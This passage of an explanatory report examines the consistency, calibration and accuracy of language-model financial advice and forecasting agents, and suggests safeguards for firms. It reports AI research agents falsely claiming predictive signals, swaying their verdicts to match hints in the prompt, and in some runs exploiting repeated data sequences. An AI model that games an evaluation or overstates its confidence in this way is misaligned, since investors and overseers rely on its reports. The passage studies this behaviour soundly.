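The programs' results also varied more between models when requests left more to the models' judgement. The six models' average Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to volatility, ranged from 0.53 to 0.56 when a request specified every rule, and from 0.33 to 0.73 when it gave only an investment goal. There is much weaker evidence that judgement increases differences between runs of one model, since Claude's portfolios and the average stock scores were stable. A long series of decisions appears to produce more variation than a single difficult one.

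### Differences between products

News reports often use "inconsistent" to describe differences in financial advice between chatbot products. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia comparison of this kind, published in the *Journal of Financial Planning* in June 2026. The researchers gave the same three scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, changing only the race and gender of the person asking for advice.

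All seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, a standard rule among financial planners. Their answers differed more on emergency savings for a 30-year-old with a family and an income of $100,000. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots' average. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. In the investment scenario, Meta AI suggested safer portfolios with fewer stocks for women.

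Peat does not mention repeating any prompts. Separating bias from chance requires running each version of the prompt more than once, as it does with Yorke's reworded instructions.

Researchers can also test many different clients, so that random differences largely cancel when they estimate the effect of a trait such as age or gender. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. But with only one answer per profile, researchers can't measure how often a model would give the same investor the same portfolio again.

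Advice can also differ because people ask in different ways. According to MIT Sloan, a language model recommended lower saving rates to people who had never used AI for financial advice. Following this advice would leave them with almost $100,000 less at age 60 than more experienced users. This was partly because users raised different topics in their questions.

Repeating a question to one chatbot doesn't show what another would recommend. In Sun and colleagues' study, the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in the investment task as in a medical one. A customer who chooses a chatbot may therefore be unknowingly choosing how cautious the advice will be.

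### Reproducibility in regulated finance

A bank may have to explain a decision to an auditor months after making it. Running the model again shows whether it still gives the same answer, but the bank needs a saved record to show the original one. Khatchadourian and Franco's system therefore stores each prompt and reply with the model version, the settings and the passages the model used. This record remains useful after the provider retires the model.

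The main concern with investment advice is whether it suits the client. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, certified financial planners must by law act in their clients' best interest, while chatbots have no such duty. A firm that relayed a chatbot's recommendations would find it hard to defend giving the same client a cautious portfolio on one run and an aggressive one on the next.

Variation also complicates model validation, the independent testing that banks carry out before they rely on a model. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, calls for validation, monitoring and documentation. A validator who ran Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin test once could have seen DeepSeek either make a profit or lose 40%. Validators therefore need repeated runs to estimate how a model usually behaves and how badly it can fail.

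Khatchadourian and Franco say that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, requires "consistent and traceable decision-making", that the Bank for International Settlements demands clear accountability, and that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission demands documentation of AI outcomes. The wording they quote concerns decisions, responsibility and records, so it does not necessarily require two reports to have identical text. Most of the documents they cite for these demands are reports and policy papers, not binding rules.

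Their own test of database queries is closer to what an auditor would need, since it accepts totals within 5% of the known value. By that standard, a bank could use a larger model whose wording varies, as long as it keeps full records and checks that the figures, citations and recommendations stay the same.

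## Investment analysis: whether confident conclusions are right

A bank that has checked a model's recommendations for consistency still doesn't know how often they turn out well. To find out, it has to compare them with market outcomes, which take a long time to become informative. Researchers have therefore tested models on simulated markets, where they know the right answer, and on forecasts of real events.

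### Why markets are a hard test

Signals in market data are weak. Suppose a predictor explains 1% of the variation in a stock index's monthly returns (an R² of 1%). Its correlation with the next month's return is then 0.1, the square root of 1%, and it correctly predicts whether the return will be above or below average only about 53% of the time. In a regression over $n$ months, its estimated effect is typically about $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from zero, so it takes about 400 months (33 years) of data to reach two standard errors.

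Forecasting many stocks at once helps less than it seems to, because share prices tend to move together. If $n$ outcomes have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as noisy as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes. With 500 stocks and a correlation of 0.3, this is only 3.3. Forecasting which stocks will beat the others removes part of the shared movement, but not the movements shared within an industry.

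Feedback is also slow. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's 70% forecasts are right 70% of the time or only 55%. The 15-point gap equals two standard errors after about 37 independent outcomes. At one forecast per quarter, that takes about nine years, much longer than providers usually keep a model version available.

### Past data that the model has already seen

Testing a model on past prices avoids the wait for outcomes, but its training data may already include them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, which announced a $765 million US government loan in 2020. The press covered what followed so heavily that any modern model's training data almost certainly includes it. The paper's measure of exposure to outcomes was clearly positive for Llama 3.3 70B up to the end of its training data in December 2023, and fell to about zero in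 the following year.

*DatedGPT* (2026) measured how much knowledge of later events inflates results. It compared models trained only on text from before a given date with versions that had also seen later text, using both to predict stock returns from the sentiment of text. The later text raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65, another's from 3.37 to 3.52 and a third's from 0.86 to 1.46. A fourth model, which predicted poorly in both versions, showed no such gain.

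*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a study that found a larger effect. The agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the end of their training data, though part of that fall may reflect a change in market conditions rather than leakage. The survey also reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge did not help.

### Simulated returns with a known answer

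In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Chang Liu (2026; not the Liu who studied majority voting) measured how often AI research agents report that they can forecast returns when the data contain no signal. Liu avoided leakage by generating the returns.

Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed candidate predictors. It could write and run code, with a limit of 40 calls. It had to either build a model that would beat the historical average, meaning the mean of all returns so far, or conclude that no model would. A separate program then scored the model on another 360 months that the agent never saw.

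Of the 350 simulated samples, 110 contained no signal. The other 240 contained one real predictor, with an R² of 0.25%, 0.5% or 1%. Liu compared the agents with a standard regression test of nine candidates (the eight predictors and the average return over the previous 12 months), corrected for the number of tests. Uncorrected, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

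| | Reported success, no signal | Reported success, R² of 1% | Detection compared with an equally lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 or +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 or −1 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 or +11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 or −26 points |
| Standard test | 8% | 56% | |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra found more real signals than the standard test but also reported many more false ones. To separate skill from leniency, Liu relaxed the test until it produced as many false alarms as each agent. The last column gives two estimates of the remaining difference, based on different sets of simulated data. For the three commercial agents, neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, was clearly worse than the test and reported success almost as often when there was no signal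 as when there was one.

The samples without a signal were somewhat harder than usual. In 51% of the 80 standard ones, at least one useless predictor looked significant at the 5% level before correction, compared with 39% in a larger simulation. But the standard test produced far fewer false alarms on the same samples.

### One sentence about evidence

The original instructions let the agents decide how much evidence was enough. Liu then added a sentence telling them to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification they had tried. Liu also reran Sol and Terra with the original instructions, in case OpenAI had changed the models, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

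| | Reported success, no signal: without → with the rule | Reported success, R² of 1%: without → with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

In the samples without a signal, 100 verdicts changed from success to no success and none changed the other way. The models also missed more real signals, and this loss was much greater for the two OpenAI models, Sol and Terra. A standard test with a 1% false alarm rate would have found about 25% of the real signals, so Sol and Terra were more cautious than the evidence required. Opus did at least as well as a comparable test, which would have found about 39%.

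What these rates mean for an investor depends on how many candidate signals are real. If a share $\pi$ of them are real, an agent detects a share $d$ of the real ones and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the others, then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{reported success}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one candidate signal in ten is real and has the strength in the table. Out of 1,000 candidates, Opus without the rule would report success on 74 of the 100 real ones and 306 of the 900 others, so about 19% of its positive verdicts would be right. With the rule, it would report success on 45 real signals and 27 false ones, raising that share to about 63%.

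The 63% is uncertain because it rests on three false alarms in 110 samples. The actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%, which would reduce the figure to 38%. The figure also depends on the assumed share of candidates that are real signals. If half were real, Opus's positive verdicts would be right 69% of the time without the rule and 94% with it.

The rule also isn't best for every investor. In the illustration, it removes 279 false signals but also 29 real ones, so an investor benefits from it unless a real signal is worth more than about ten times what a false one costs.

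### Suggestion and repetition

Another experiment tested whether the agents' conclusions depended on what they expected to find. Liu gave them the same data and either added no comment or told them, in one sentence, that prior research indicated a genuine signal or that success was very unlikely. Some of the 160 samples had a real predictor and others did not.

| | Told success is unlikely | No comment | Told prior research supports it |
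|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The encouraging sentence increased false alarms too. This experiment's returns came from reshuffled blocks of historical data, and some of Terra's models exploited repeated sequences. Even when Liu counted all those runs against the effect, Terra's rates under the two sentences differed by 42 points.

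Repeating a run without changing the prompt had a smaller effect. On 40 samples that Liu ran three times, two runs of the same sample gave different verdicts 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. For Qwen3-32B, the published figures imply about 47%, close to the rate expected from random verdicts.

Running the commercial agents again on the same data would expose some of their false alarms, but not most. Opus's three runs all agreed on 80% of the repeated samples that contained no signal. Only about a quarter of the variation in its verdicts came from differences between runs on the same data. The rest came from differences between samples, such as how convincing the useless predictors happened to look.

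### Stated probabilities and outcomes

The agents also gave a probability that their model would beat the historical average over the next 360 months. The table covers the runs in which they predicted success.

| | Average stated probability | Share of models that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

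All four were overconfident, by 18 to 46 percentage points. A run counted as a failure if the agent submitted no model that the program could score, which may have lowered some success rates. A real but weak predictor can also do worse than the average over 360 months, so the success rates don't show how many signals were real. But the agents should have allowed for that risk in their probabilities.

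The probabilities also contained little information beyond the verdict. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5% rule, the agent predicted success exactly when its stated probability was at least 50%. Using the probability as well as the verdict improved a prediction's Brier score by at most 0.005, so a positive verdict at 75% was hardly more trustworthy than one at 55%.

These results come from simple simulated markets with at most one real predictor, which the standard test examined directly. Agents might have more of an advantage where useful patterns are complex. But in these markets, using an agent's model when the agent gave a positive verdict, and the historical average otherwise, produced worse forecasts than relying on the standard test. When the true R² was 1%, the commercial agents' forecasts had an R² of 0.16% to 0.17% on the new data, compared with 0.23% for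 the test.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a trade gains 4 if the forecast is right and loses 6 if it is wrong. With a probability $p$ of success, its expected value is

$$4p - 6(1-p) = 10p - 6$$

The trade is worth making only if $p$ exceeds 60%. At a stated probability of 70%, its expected value appears to be +1.0, but if such forecasts are right only 55% of the time, it is actually −0.5. An investor who made 100 of these trades would expect to gain 100 but would lose 50 on average. An underconfident model that reported 55% when the true figure was 70% would lead the investor to pass up a profitable trade.

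Overconfidence can cause losses even on favourable bets by making the stakes too large. The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes capital grow fastest over many bets. For a bet that doubles or loses the stake, it is a fraction $2p - 1$ of capital, where $p$ is the probability of winning. If the stated probability is 70%, the stake is 40% of capital. If the true probability is 55%, the stake should be 10%, and capital then grows by about 0.5% per bet in the long run. Staking 40% instead shrinks capital by about 4.4% per bet, even though each bet has a positive expected value.

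### Forecasts of real events

Models do better when they forecast public events and can search for information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions as of July 1, 2026, such as whether UK economic growth would exceed a given figure. The questions covered finance, the economy and seven other areas. The models could search only material published before that date and could not see prediction-market prices.

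GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.173 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.181, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Their calibration errors differed more, at 0.058 for Astra and 0.110 for Opus. With 287 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could show an error of up to about 0.06 by chance. Astra's result is therefore consistent with good calibration, while Opus was probably miscalibrated.

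For 54 of the questions, the researchers could compare the models with prices on Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. With search, six of the eight models did about as well as the market, but all eight did worse than the market without it. Search also misled the models on 11 of the 287 questions, seven of them about finance. In one case the researchers traced, several models gave more weight to an unofficial but specific report than to a newer official statement.

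Access to search seems to explain much of the difference from less favourable results. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the wording of Polymarket questions. Four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from always predicting the average frequency of "yes". Only 14 of those questions were about finance, too few to judge the models on that subject.

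Evidence on economic statistics is encouraging, but it concerns accuracy rather than calibration. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search for six months on estimating 16 US indicators before the official figures were released. GPT-5 tied with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists on the main score, which gave more weight to indicators that move share prices. The models gave single figures without probabilities, so the study doesn't show whether they were less confident in their less accurate estimates.

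Models have more trouble stating how uncertain a number is. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Its 1,000 questions included one about the size of the 2025 silver shortage. When the models had access to a news archive, their ranges contained the true value between 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek V3.2) and 79.1% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Ranges for very large numbers missed most often. An investor who used such ranges to plan for bad outcomes would see values fall outside them at least twice as often as expected.

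Language models were less accurate than human forecasters in two studies, though such comparisons have changed quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that models were well behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, and did worse on economic than on political questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.161 to 0.183 for three models, including the 2024 model GPT-4o, and 0.084 for a community of human forecasters. When the models gave probabilities of about 50%, the events usually happened less often than that.

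In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems. The leading system combines several models with its own search process, so its result doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

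An investor has to beat the market price, which is harder than matching good forecasters. If a contract that pays 1 costs 0.60 and the event has a 60% chance of happening, an investor with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 60% earns nothing on average. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came close.

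### The study behind the 57% headlines

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI chatbots got 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. The questions covered pensions, tax, debt, savings and similar subjects, so the figure is not evidence about investment forecasts.

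Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models each of 121 questions five times. The headline figure excludes one retired model. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This is a demanding standard, since a model that included each of five required items 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of the time.

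More than half of the failures were incomplete answers. Saturn classed 37.1% of failures as generally incomplete and another 18.4% as missing a required figure, limit or deadline, which together make up about 32% of all answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. "Wrong or incomplete" therefore describes the 57% of answers that failed better than "wrong" does.

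Some of the errors could still be expensive. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes a pension tax mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 charge. Other answers advised people in debt to pay off their most expensive loans before rent and council tax, which could put them at risk of eviction. Omitting a deadline can also be serious.

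Accuracy varied widely by model and by question, averaging 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode was the most accurate model overall, at 61%, but it failed 67% of the hard questions. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable. The published percentages also measure accuracy, not calibration, although, according to the report, the wrong answers sounded as authoritative as the right ones.

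### Safeguards for decisions

Fixing the decision rule before the analysis has the most direct support. Liu's single sentence removed most of the false alarms, but the agents still chose their own statistical test, and two became far too cautious. A firm should therefore specify the significance level, the test, the benchmark and the correction for repeated attempts. It should also fix the wording of the request, since one remark about prior research changed so many verdicts.

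A separate evaluator prevents the agent from judging its own work. Liu applied a standard test to the agents' models using only the 360 months they had not seen. This kept false alarms to 5% or less but detected only 25% to 28% of the real signals. If one candidate in ten were real and the false-alarm rate were 5%, a positive result would be right about 36% to 38% of the time. That is no better than the cautious estimate for Opus with the 5% rule, but the firm can work out the error rate in advance and doesn't depend on how a particular agent interprets an instruction. The evaluation data must be new to the model, so a past period covered by its training text is unsuitable.

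Recalibration corrects stated confidence using past results. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges that should contain the answer to an estimation question 99% of the time, but the ranges did so only 65% of the time. The researchers then widened the ranges by an amount based on the models' errors on other questions, and the adjusted ranges contained the answer 99% of the time. This works if new questions resemble the old ones, which is risky to assume when market conditions change. Training a model with calibration rewards has a similar weakness on unfamiliar questions.

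In Liu's data, recalibration would lower Sol's average after a positive verdict from 69% to 48%. If the earlier trade, which needs 60%, depended on Sol's model beating the historical average, the investor would reject it after a typical positive verdict. Rejecting the trade avoids a loss, but recalibration doesn't identify which verdicts are right.

A firm can also refer doubtful cases to a person. For the trade that gains 4 or loses 6, a reviewer who always knew the right answer would add an expected value of

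$$\min\{4p,\; 6(1-p)\}$$

because the review either finds a gain that the firm would have missed or prevents a loss. This is highest, at 2.4, when $p$ is 60%. If a review costs 1, it is worthwhile for probabilities between 25% and 83%. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the range should be narrower in practice. The probability must be recalibrated first, since an overconfident model would push too many cases above the upper limit.

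Some questions should go to a person however confident the model is. Saturn's results support this for questions that combine several tax rules, because even the best model failed two-thirds of Saturn's hard questions. The firm can then refer questions by type, which it can identify before the model answers.
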